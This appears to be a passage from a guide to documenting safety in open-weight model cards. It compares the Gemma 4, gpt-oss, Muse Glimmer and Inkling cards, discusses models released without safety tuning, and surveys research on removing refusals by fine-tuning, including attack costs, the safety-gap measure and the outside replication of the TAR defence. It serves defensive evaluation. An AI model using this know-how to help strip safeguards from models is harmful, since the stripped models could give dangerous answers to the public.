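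The Gemma and Muse Glimmer cards have longer lists of limitations but less about safeguards. Google DeepMind writes that models may misread sarcasm or state outdated facts. Meta mentions mistakes in long chains of reasoning and weaker performance in some languages. Neither card describes any kind of harmful request that its model tends to accept.

### Whether the card discloses removal

Of the four, only OpenAI directly warns readers that attackers could train the refusals away. It supports the warning with its own attempt to do so, described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. But the warning is about "determined attackers", so a clinic would not think it applied to them. The gpt-oss card has no warning that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, which is the more likely problem for most deployers.

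Thinking Machines Lab mentions that it tested "refusal-suppressed variants" of Inkling to estimate what the model could do with its safeguards removed. A specialist will conclude from this that the safeguards can be removed, but a clinic's developer might read it as a detail of the testing, since the part of the model card addressed to deployers doesn't refer to it again.

Google DeepMind comes closest to discussing the removal of safeguards in its model card's paragraph on malicious use, where it writes that "technical limitations" and education can help against such use. The card does not mention that a malicious user can remove one of those limitations, refusal training.

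Unsloth's copy of the Muse Glimmer card also doesn't mention removal of the safeguards. Meta went a little further with Muse Spark Open. It writes in its announcement that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it therefore gave the model additional safety training. Readers have to follow a link to learn what those considerations are. In the same announcement, Meta invites developers to fine-tune the model, which PyTorch supported from the day of release.

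The omission matters more for this model than for a small one. When Meta assessed the original Muse Spark, a closed model, it judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities were likely to reach its "high risk" category before safeguards but were acceptable after them. For an open model, the rating before safeguards is the more relevant one. The Muse Spark Open announcement gives only Meta's conclusion that the model met its thresholds for release and showed "strong safeguards", and refers to the model card for details.

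A card should also cover safeguards that are likely to survive tampering, chiefly the removal of dangerous text before training. OpenAI describes filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular. Google DeepMind specifies its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data, and otherwise refers to filtering for "quality and safety". Thinking Machines Lab writes only that its processing *may* include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives", so a reader can't tell whether the company removed anything dangerous.

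### What deployers should do

Meta's advice has changed over three years. The Llama 2 model card, published in July 2023, warned that Meta had tested the model only in English. It told developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deploying the model. With the model, Meta also released a responsible-use guide that took developers through the stages of building a product, from choosing a use to filtering inputs and outputs and letting users report problems.

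In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, which deployers could download and run as an external filter. By Llama 3.1, Meta was telling developers in the model card to deploy the model only as part of a larger system with guardrails, such as Llama Guard 3.

The Muse Glimmer card keeps the advice about systems but no longer names the filter. Meta "strongly" recommends additional guardrails "as required or appropriate", and human confirmation before the model takes an action it can't undo. A developer who hasn't heard of Llama Guard would have to find it under "Llama Protections" on Meta's website, which also lists a developer use guide. Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor, names Llama Guard in the Inkling card and recommends making that kind of filter part of the deployment, especially for consumer products.

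In the Gemma 4 card, Google DeepMind encourages developers to use "appropriate content safety safeguards" and links to its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance and tools that covers testing, tuning and Google's ShieldGemma filters. The card doesn't mention the filters, so a deployer has to follow the link to learn about them.

Google's rules on prohibited uses have also become less prominent. To download the first Gemma, people had to review and agree to Google's licence, according to Google's *Gemma Model Card*. The terms for those early models included a Prohibited Use Policy, which banned attempts to circumvent safety filters, among other things. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card* still listed Google's own licence. Gemma 4 is under Apache 2.0, which has no list of prohibited uses, and its card does not mention the policy. The ban probably stopped few malicious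 users, but everyone else could learn from it that the filters could be circumvented.

OpenAI gives general advice to add safeguards, but its most practical instructions are in the passages on system messages and hidden reasoning, which appear in separate parts of a long document.

Thinking Machines Lab gives the most direct advice for the clinic, telling deployers to avoid using Inkling for medical decisions "without additional fine-tuning, domain-specific validation, and human oversight". These are sensible requirements for medical use, but the Inkling card does not mention that fine-tuning can erode refusals. A clinic that follows the advice carefully could therefore end up with a model that refuses less than the one it downloaded.

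### The answers side by side

| Question | Muse Glimmer, in the copy from Unsloth | Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind | gpt-oss, from OpenAI | Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model refuse, and in which test? | "Standard alignment for refusal of harmful requests"; no refusal score | "Minimal policy violations" in five kinds of content; no figures | Content that OpenAI's policies disallow; about level with o4-mini in its own tests and on jailbreaks | FORTRESS adversarial 78.0%, benign 95.9%; StrongREJECT 98.6% |
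| Which failures does the releaser name? | "Inaccurate, biased, or objectionable responses" | Factual errors, missed nuance; no type of harmful request | Weaker at stopping users from "overriding system messages" | Complying with "role-play and indirectly framed prompts" |
| Does it disclose removal? | No | No | Yes: attackers could "bypass safety refusals" | Indirectly, through "refusal-suppressed variants" |
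| What should the deployer do? | Add guardrails "as required or appropriate" | "Exercise caution" and add suitable safeguards | "Implement extra safeguards"; keep raw reasoning from users | Add a filter "such as Llama Guard"; test for the intended use |
| What is missing? | How the model behaves without filters; the effect of fine-tuning | Whether the results apply to the base model; the effect of fine-tuning | Accidental loss of refusals through harmless fine-tuning | The same accidental loss, though the card recommends fine-tuning |

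### Common faults

Generic disclaimers are the most common fault. Meta writes that Muse Glimmer "carries known and unknown risks" and that its testing could not cover all scenarios. The Llama 2 card contained a very similar sentence in 2023. On its page for Muse Glimmer, NVIDIA advises deployers to evaluate safety for their use and "add appropriate guardrails". These statements are true, but they would be equally true of any language model. A writer can check for this by replacing the model's name with a competitor's. If the sentence is still accurate, it won't help anyone choose between the models or prepare for the particular risks of either.

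A sentence can become generic when the text around it changes. Meta's list of out-of-scope uses for Muse Glimmer includes anything "prohibited by the Apache 2.0 License terms". A similar line in the Llama 3.1 card referred to Meta's long and specific acceptable use policy. Since Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what people use software for, the new line excludes almost nothing. In Unsloth's copy, the reference to Meta's usage policy has an empty placeholder instead of a link.

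A second fault is comparing the model with others instead of measuring it. Thinking Machines Lab writes that Inkling's remaining risks are what "you would see from any open-weight model". This may be true of the type of failure, since many models are vulnerable to role-play prompts, but the rate of failure varies widely. In the company's own table, the six open-weight models score between 36.0% and 78.0% on adversarial FORTRESS requests, and Inkling scores highest, so the comparison hides one of the model's strengths.

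Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), published two weeks later, repeats the sentence in a safety section that is almost identical apart from the model's name. But the smaller model scored 71.6% on adversarial requests, a shortfall of 28.4 points, which is nearly a third more than Inkling's 22.0. The card's table also includes one open-weight model at 32.0% and another at 86.3%, so "any open-weight model" covers an even wider range there. A deployer who switched to the cheaper model and compared only the text would see no difference in safety.

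Giving advice that a small deployer can't follow is also a fault. Thinking Machines Lab tells deployers to evaluate Inkling's performance, safety and fairness for their own use, language and population. Meta recommends building dedicated evaluation datasets for Muse Glimmer, which it designed to run on a home computer. A bank can do this, but a clinic with one part-time developer probably can't, and will likely skip the step while remaining responsible for it. Installing Llama Guard is much more realistic because the filter is already trained. Releasers could make the testing advice realistic too by publishing a small set of harmless test prompts with the released model's answers.

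### The case for short cards

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, observed, not as praise, that Inkling's card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs. He found the training-data document it links to even shorter, with "almost nothing of interest in it". But the short card works better than the long ones in one respect, because the weakness it names, the remedy and an example of a suitable filter all appear in one paragraph. A developer reading the gpt-oss card has to get through pages on architecture and benchmarks to learn that system messages are a weak defence.

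A short card also takes less work to keep up to date, and a small releaser that could never write thirty pages can still produce one. The danger is that a releaser will use brevity as an excuse to leave out the uncomfortable parts. Inkling's vague line about data filtering could have specified what the company removed without being any longer.

Length doesn't have to decide the matter, because the answers to the five questions are short. For Inkling, a few sentences would do:

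> In our tests, the released model scored 78.0% on adversarial FORTRESS requests and 95.9% on harmless ones, where higher is better. It sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play or asks indirectly. Anyone with the weights can train its refusals away, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident. We recommend running a filter such as Llama Guard and repeating the refusal test after every change to the weights.

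Researchers need much more detail than this, including the test settings and the types of request that failed, and that detail belongs in a linked report. But the report has to be available when people start downloading the model. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open with a model card and a promise that the full evaluation report would be available "soon".

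## Releasing a model without safety tuning and saying so

Some developers release models that they never trained to refuse requests. Mistral AI published the best-known example in September 2023, a chat model whose documentation states that it "does not have any moderation mechanism". The following March, xAI released its Grok-1 model without training it further after pretraining. A notice like Mistral's is short, true and hard to mistake for a promise of safety, but it omits how often the model gives dangerous answers, which varies a great deal among models with similar notices.

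### Three kinds of model without refusals

People use "uncensored" and "unmoderated" for three kinds of model that a card should keep apart.

A base model, such as Grok-1, doesn't refuse because nobody has taught it to hold a conversation.

An instruct model without safety tuning, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse any. People with no technical skill can get usable answers from it, so the missing safeguard affects them directly.

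A stripped derivative used to refuse, until someone other than the releaser trained the refusals away.

Mistral and xAI knew what they had left out and could document it. When someone removes the safeguards from a copy of a model, only that person can document the removal. If they reuse the original model card, deployers will read about refusals that the copy no longer makes.

Hugging Face's Zephyr models are instruct models without safety tuning, though they are easy to mistake for models whose safeguards were removed. The company built them from Mistral's base model, using conversations that ChatGPT had generated. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that removing the "in-built alignment" of this data made the model more helpful, but also likely to produce problematic text on request. Hugging Face removed the alignment from the data,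 and the base model had no refusals to lose.

### How Mistral came to disclose it

Mistral put its weights on a file-sharing network, where nobody could delete them, and announced them on Twitter with little more than a link. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, then published the model's answers to 178 questions. The answers included instructions for murder and a discussion of the benefits of ethnic cleansing, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*.

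Röttger's main objection was that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all. He told 404 Media that if the company meant to share an unmoderated model, it needed to be "explicit about that from the get go". 404 Media established from an archived copy of the release page that Mistral added its notice only after he had posted his results. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write in *XSTest* that they had sent Mistral examples of the model's unsafe behaviour shortly before it added the notice. The notice was therefore a response to a critic, and the first people to download the model did not have it.

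Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes the instruct model as "a quick demonstration" that the base model is easy to fine-tune. The company hopes to work with the community on guardrails so that people can use the model in "environments requiring moderated outputs". Mistral gives no examples of such environments, but a clinic's chatbot is surely one.

Some people welcomed the lack of moderation. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, praised the release on Twitter. TechSpot's *OpenAI competitor Mistral brings open-source language models back to the forefront* gave the missing moderation as the reason people could use the model "without restriction", though Mistral had used nearly the same phrase about the software licence. A reader of the article could have mistaken a safety warning for a selling point.

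Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder, defended the decision a week after the release. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write useful software or malware. In his view, the safest approach is to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it what not to answer. He held that the application's maker is responsible for distributing it safely, and that the model company should supply the tools.

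### What the notice left out

Röttger and colleagues gave the instruct model 200 dangerous requests. It fully refused 23.5% of them, partly refused 12.5% and complied with the other 64%. Vidgen and colleagues used 100 requests, and their annotators judged about half of the model's answers unsafe. Meta's Llama 2, which had been through several rounds of safety training, gave no unsafe answers in the same test.

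A model with no moderation mechanism therefore still refused nearly a quarter of dangerous requests outright. These refusals probably came from the public conversation data that Mistral trained it on, since the makers of similar models reported finding refusals in theirs. They are unreliable. When 404 Media asked the model how to beat one's wife, it refused and suggested a therapist, but it explained how to attack a woman in the street. A developer who tried only the first question could have concluded that the model had safeguards.

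Vidgen and colleagues also tested five other models whose makers had acknowledged leaving safety out:

| Model | What its makers acknowledged | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-α | "Likely to generate problematic text when prompted" | 9% |
| Vicuna | Their work "largely neglects safety" | 24% |
| Zephyr-β | The same sentence as for Zephyr-α | 36% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No "moderation mechanisms" | 49% |
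| Wizard-Mega | "Can produce problematic outputs" | 50% |
| Open Assistant | "Not designed to avoid harmful or undesirable behavior" | 60% |

Readers could not have predicted this order from the wording. The two Zephyr models had the same base model, training data and warning, and differed only in training details such as the number of passes over the data. Yet one gave unsafe answers four times as often as the other. The percentages are rough because each model got only 100 requests, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

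Mistral soon offered a remedy, a four-sentence system message telling the model to avoid harmful content. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper on the model, reports that with this message the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the company's own test, but gives no figure for the model without it. Outside researchers found that the message greatly improved safety, though the model still fully complied with seven of 200 dangerous requests in Röttger and colleagues' test and gave 10 unsafe answers out of 100 in Vidgen and colleagues' test.

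The system message also raised the model's rate of full refusals on harmless questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. The refused questions included one from a film director about blowing up a fake hospital. The message worked inconsistently too, as the model declined to justify discrimination against some groups but readily justified it against trans and disabled people. Still, a clinic could have added the message in a minute and would have been much better off. The limitations section of *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v01*, Mistral AI's card for the model in Microsoft's catalogue, repeats the notice but doesn't mention the system message.

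Jiang and colleagues also suggest using the model to moderate itself by classifying prompts and answers. In their test, 99.4% of the prompts it accepted were acceptable, and it accepted 95.6% of the acceptable ones. Vidgen and colleagues tried Mistral's moderation prompt on the answers they had collected, and it correctly identified 75% of the unsafe answers but only 38% of the safe ones. Their test was harder, because even the safe answers were replies to dangerous questions. But a deployer using it as a filter might have blocked many sensible replies to worried patients.

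### What Mistral has done since

Mensch still supported openness in 2024, telling TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." He argued that lawmakers should regulate how people use the models.

He has, however, supplied more of the tools he said model companies should provide. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) announced a classifier that sorts text into nine categories, the same one that moderates the company's chatbot. The classifier runs as an online service, so a clinic that downloaded a model to keep patient data on its premises would have to send that data off-site to use it.

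The company's newer filter, Shieldstral, avoids that problem. Deployers write their own rules in plain language, so a clinic could add one about dosages. Mistral released the filter's weights in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). With 3 billion weights, it scored 91.3% on a test of how well filters adapt to new rules, against 94.1% for an OpenAI filter with 20 billion, according to *Shieldstral* (2026).

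Mistral's recent chat models also refuse more by default. *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test that put 30 forbidden requests directly to the models. A model from December 2025 refused 77% of the requests, while two from March and May 2026 refused 93% to 97%, about as many as comparable models from other companies.

The author writes that Mistral publishes no safety evaluations. If so, its documentation has not kept up with its models. In 2023 developers knew to assume that the chat model had no safeguards, but the December 2025 model refused about three in four requests, and without published results a developer could easily have mistaken it for a fully safety-tuned one.

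### Grok-1 and other base models

xAI released Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes it as the "raw base model checkpoint" from pretraining and explains that the company had not fine-tuned it for any application, "such as dialogue". Specialists will infer that it had no refusal training either. Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* spelled this out for everyone else: the model had gone through no alignment training, and users shouldn't expect it to chat well.

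The model's size also limited who could use it. Grok-1 has 314 billion weights, and running it took eight data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone with that equipment who wanted a chatbot still had to train the model to hold a conversation. They could decide then whether to teach it to refuse. In *xAI releases Grok base model*, another LessWrong discussion, one commenter could think of hardly any other model that a company had released right after pretraining.

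Releasers more often publish a base model beside a tuned version, and the documentation should then make clear which is which. The Gemma 4 card fails to do this for its safety results. In the card for its base model, *mistralai-Mistral-7B-v01*, Mistral AI explains that the model is pretrained and "therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". This is clearer than xAI's wording because it gives the reason. But the card for the instruct model has almost the same sentence, although that model is much more likely to give an ordinary user a direct answer.

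### The case for plain release

Refusal training can make a model worse at harmless work. With its original system message, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions in Röttger and colleagues' test. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asked how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process and got a lecture about the rights of other users. An untuned model is more useful to a programmer or crime novelist, and it lets developers choose rules that suit their product.

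Releasing a model without safety tuning also helps researchers. Röttger and colleagues could measure the effect of a system message because little else restrained their model. Researchers are also the people most likely to understand a one-line notice that a model lacks safety tuning.

Supporters also argue that an honest notice is better than a refusal score that stops being true after fine-tuning. This is a good argument when developers read the notice. The clinic that trains a model on its appointment letters would know from the start that it needed a filter. But the people who end up using a model may never see its card. Vidgen and colleagues used the open models in their study through Replicate, a company that runs models for customers over the internet. Replicate's customers don't need to visit the releaser's page. Careful documentation doesn't seem to attract users either. Among the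 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's downloads and how much its card covered governance. So we can't assume that everyone running an untuned model chose it because it was untuned.

The remaining argument for releasing a model without safety tuning is that users can remove refusals anyway. Adding refusals does little to prevent misuse by people determined enough to remove them or find a copy without them. But the argument doesn't apply to most people, who use a model as released.

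### The case against it

Leaving out safety tuning does the most serious harm to users who don't intend to hurt anyone else. In Vidgen and colleagues' test, Mistral 7B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 11 of the 20 requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, while Llama 2 answered all 20 safely. A distressed person could type any of those requests and would not fine-tune a model first.

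Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that real users may seldom phrase requests as bluntly as the test prompts, and that many developers put filters or system messages around a model before the public sees it. According to Sifted, Mistral's customers were building chatbots for companies within weeks of the release. Some of them probably added protection. The unsafe test answers don't measure how many people were harmed, but they show what happens when a developer adds no protection, which is most likely in a small organisation like the clinic.

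Critics also worry that releasing a model without safety tuning helps the least skilled wrongdoers. 404 Media grants that much of what the model provides is already online, but points out that a Google search for how to kill one's wife leads first to a domestic violence hotline. An untuned model presents no such obstacle. This probably matters most for impulsive people who would give up after one refusal, since a more patient person could find a model with its safeguards removed. The worry hardly applies to Grok-1, which needs eight data-centre processors to run. It is much greater for a small, capable model that runs on a laptop, and small models are far more capable now than in 2023.

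On this evidence, releasing a model without safety tuning and saying so is easy to defend for a base model that only developers can use, and harder to defend for an instruct model that anyone can talk to. Mistral could have kept most of the benefits by also publishing a safety-tuned version and recommending it to people building products for the public.

### What the card should state

The card should start by stating which safety measures the releaser did not take. "No moderation mechanism" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the model lacks refusal training, a filter or both. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card template that separates these. The releaser marks the model as base or instruction-tuned, then answers yes or no for safety-specific tuning and for filtering. The releaser also reports whether other models' outputs influenced the model's refusals, which would have helped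 to explain the stray refusals from Mistral's model.

The documentation should next report what the untuned model produced in tests. Chae and colleagues make benchmark scores optional, but they want releasers to record how the model responds to direct harmful requests, indirect ones and role-play. For an untuned model, the result for direct requests is essential, because the warnings in the table above cover results ranging from 9% to 60%. The releaser should publish this result alongside the recommended system message.

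The card should also name the uses for which extra protection is necessary. "Environments requiring moderated outputs" leaves the reader to decide whether a clinic is one. Using the results that outside researchers later obtained, Mistral could have written:

> We trained this model to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, and it comes with no filter. It refuses some requests anyway, so a few trial questions will not show how it behaves. In a test of 100 dangerous requests in English, it gave 49 unsafe answers, including 11 to the 20 requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. With our recommended system message, it gave 10 unsafe answers in total. It needs a filter on its answers before it is used in any product for the public, especially one for patients or children.

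Refusal tests are designed for models that answer questions, so a base model needs different wording. xAI could have written that it had not trained Grok-1 to refuse dangerous requests or tested how the model would respond to them, and that anyone who turned it into a chatbot would have to add refusals and a filter themselves.

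## Measuring how easily safeguards can be removed

A refusal score doesn't measure how much work it would take to remove a model's refusals, or how dangerous the model would be afterwards. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure both. Several of the most encouraging results failed when other people repeated the tests, so anyone releasing a model who wants to include such a measurement in the model card needs to know what went wrong.

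### Budget, compliance, capability and baseline

A tampering test needs a limit on the attacker's resources, because any safeguard fails after enough further training. Researchers usually express this limit in training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training software slightly adjusts the weights. Steps are easy to count but hard to compare, because batches differ in size. Researchers can also count examples, tokens (word fragments), computing time or money. Casper and colleagues treat the lack of a common measure as one reason published results are hard to compare and trust.

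For a reader outside the field, the easiest measure of an attack's difficulty to understand is its cost in money. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the longest published attacks, which trained models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text and took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, says this probably cost about $200. Casper and colleagues think that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. One person could afford either amount. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, though, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost grows with a model's size. The attacker also has to find harmful training examples, and Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle that is.

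Researchers can measure how well an attack removes safeguards by harmful compliance, the share of dangerous requests that the model answers after the attack. Some use a graded score instead. For example, the StrongREJECT benchmark's automatic grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is.

A model whose refusals have been removed can give convincing but wrong answers, and a test that counts only compliance would miss the errors. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally until someone removes their refusals, and then to give faulty instructions. The defence met his criteria in seven of eight models. After an attack, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests contained fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. Repeated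 sampling still recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on one model. The study focused on attackers who have no independent way to check the answers.

Tampering can also damage a model's general abilities. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test of 21 models, measured this with a general-knowledge exam. When the researchers searched only for the most harmful answers, one Qwen model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. That model had a high harmfulness score but probably could not have given anyone much practical help. The researchers therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its original exam score.

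Finally, a knowledge score needs a baseline, because a model can score well enough to look dangerous through guessing and general knowledge alone. The best baseline comes from giving the same test to a model that never learned the dangerous material.

### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying a measure of its knowledge by a measure of its compliance. Asking the model realistic dangerous questions and comparing its answers with those of experts would be more direct, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

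The knowledge score comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but test expert knowledge close to what weapons work requires. Dombrowski and colleagues count whichever of the four options the model rates most probable as its answer, so the score measures knowledge even when the model would refuse to reply. The compliance score is the share of requests that the model answers in a separate set of about 1,100 openly dangerous ones.

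They call the product of the two scores effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the amount by which it rises when someone removes the safeguards:

> safety gap = (A₂ × C₂) − (A₁ × C₁)

A₁ and C₁ are the accuracy and compliance of the released model, and A₂ and C₂ are the same scores after removal.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly, with or without its safeguards, and complies with 5% of dangerous requests as released and 95% after tampering. Its effective dangerous capability, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, rises from 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 to 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The safety gap is the difference, 0.54.

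A model with no knowledge of the subject would get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. If its compliance changes in the same way, its safety gap is 0.2375 − 0.0125 = 0.225, even though it could not help anyone build anything.

The remedy is to choose a floor, the accuracy that a model could reach without the relevant knowledge, and rescale the scores so that the floor counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

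> corrected accuracy = (accuracy − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.25, the guessing model's gap falls to 0 and the other model's to 0.42. But 0.25 is too low for this benchmark, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. With a floor of 0.46, the gap of 0.54 shrinks to 0.23.

The choice of floor also affects Dombrowski and colleagues' main finding, that the safety gap widens as models get larger. They tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but typically raised compliance from under 5% to as much as 95%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. With the safeguards in place, most of the Llama models stayed below 0.05 on effective dangerous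 capability whatever their size, so anyone who tested only the released versions would have missed the trend.

The table applies each floor to these accuracies. It assumes for simplicity that compliance always rises from 5% to 95%.

| Floor | Guessing model (25% accuracy) | Invented model (60%) | Smallest Llama 3 (about 55%) | Largest Llama 3 (about 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
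| 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Without a correction, the largest model's gap is about one and a half times the smallest model's. The ratio rises to two with a floor of 0.25 and to more than four with a floor of 0.46. The correction therefore strengthens the finding, but a published figure can depend heavily on an undisclosed floor.

The formula also assumes that a model applies its knowledge as well to dangerous requests as to harmless exam questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it overestimates the danger if that is untrue. It leaves out the quality of the answers too. The Llama models whose safeguards they removed by fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on ordinary trivia questions, while a method that needs no training left the quality almost unchanged. The figure for the largest model rests on fine-tuning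 alone, because they couldn't apply the other method to it. In a shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), they add that their datasets are small and that they left out several known kinds of attack, so a more persistent attacker might find a wider gap.

The formula also does not include the attacker's budget, so two models could have the same safety gap even if removing refusals cost $5 for one and $5,000 for the other.

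### A defence that passed its developers' tests

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by training models to resist tampering. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as suppressed knowledge of weapons. Then they repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjust the weights so that the attack fails. A second training objective keeps the model's ordinary abilities close to what they were.

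Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and attacked it by fine-tuning in 26 different ways, mostly for 500 steps. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. After the attacks, models with other defences averaged between 61% and 66%, and the TAR model averaged 35.2%. On chemical security and cybersecurity, TAR kept the model within four percentage points of the 25% expected from guessing. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

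Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, downloaded the TAR model and repeated three of the original biosecurity attacks with the original code. Their only change was to let randomness vary between runs, and they ran each attack five times. For all three attacks, the best run recovered more than 60% accuracy, close to the model's level before it had any defence. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. Those figures were within the range that Qi and colleagues saw, so the original report was accurate about the runs it described, but an attacker who fails can try again.

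The dangerous knowledge had also stayed in the model. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing when the testers used the standard question format, but above 45% when they presented the same questions slightly differently. Fine-tuning a later version on biology text that it was supposed to remember largely restored the knowledge that the defence was meant to remove. Similarly, a model protected by another defence, Representation Noising, largely went back to answering harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Testing only whether a model shows dangerous knowledge therefore can't establish whether that knowledge has been removed.

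Qi and colleagues quote a claim from Tamirisa and colleagues that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps by 28 adversaries. Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised the claim to hundreds of steps and 26 adversaries. TAR made some attacks harder, and Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still require more resources from an attacker in some cases. They object to general claims of durability based on a limited set of attacks.

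### Claimed resistance and outside tests

Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in outside tests, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to around several hundred training steps.

These two figures are in different units, though Hossain and colleagues give both in steps when they repeat the comparison. If each step uses 32 examples, 300 steps amount to 9,600 examples, which would fall within the range that developers claim, so some of the apparent gap may come from the units. But Qi and colleagues used the developers' own attacks and still got a different result, which shows that a real gap remains.

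Hossain and colleagues tried to standardize these tests by using one procedure for every model. They attacked 21 models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways, two of which were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. For each pairing of model and attack, they made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general knowledge mostly intact. On the StrongREJECT grader's scale from 0 to 1, every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

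Five of the 21 models had special defences against tampering or misuse. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model it defended scored only about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from the model not following the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. It would be hard to persuade a deployer to use a defence that made a model this much worse.

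Larger models were no safer in a smaller follow-up experiment. With 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83. The experiment covered only two large models and did not measure how much more it cost to attack them.

Hossain and colleagues also support the earlier warning about harmless fine-tuning. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. They kept the most harmful of many attempts, so a clinic that trains a model once on its appointment letters would probably see a smaller effect. The clinic still has a reason to check, since it may not know whether its settings are among those that weaken the safeguards.

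### Models that never learned the material

Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that rely on refusal. To test data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect biology words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

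They also made the test harder to pass by guessing. They removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. A releaser that can't afford to train a second, filtered model could at least make these changes to its knowledge test.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on dangerous biology text, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered knowledge, though it quickly undid the added defences. On this evidence, filtering is the only one of these safeguards that a clinic could expect to survive its own fine-tuning. But it covers only the filtered subject, so it wouldn't stop the model from giving patients dangerous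 advice.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether supplying the missing information undoes the effect of filtering. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and put each question to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. One defence added after pretraining stopped models from using the abstracts, but no defence or combination of defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They point out that a person who can search for the right papers can also read them, so a model that needs them may add little. That is less reassuring if the attacker can't understand the papers.

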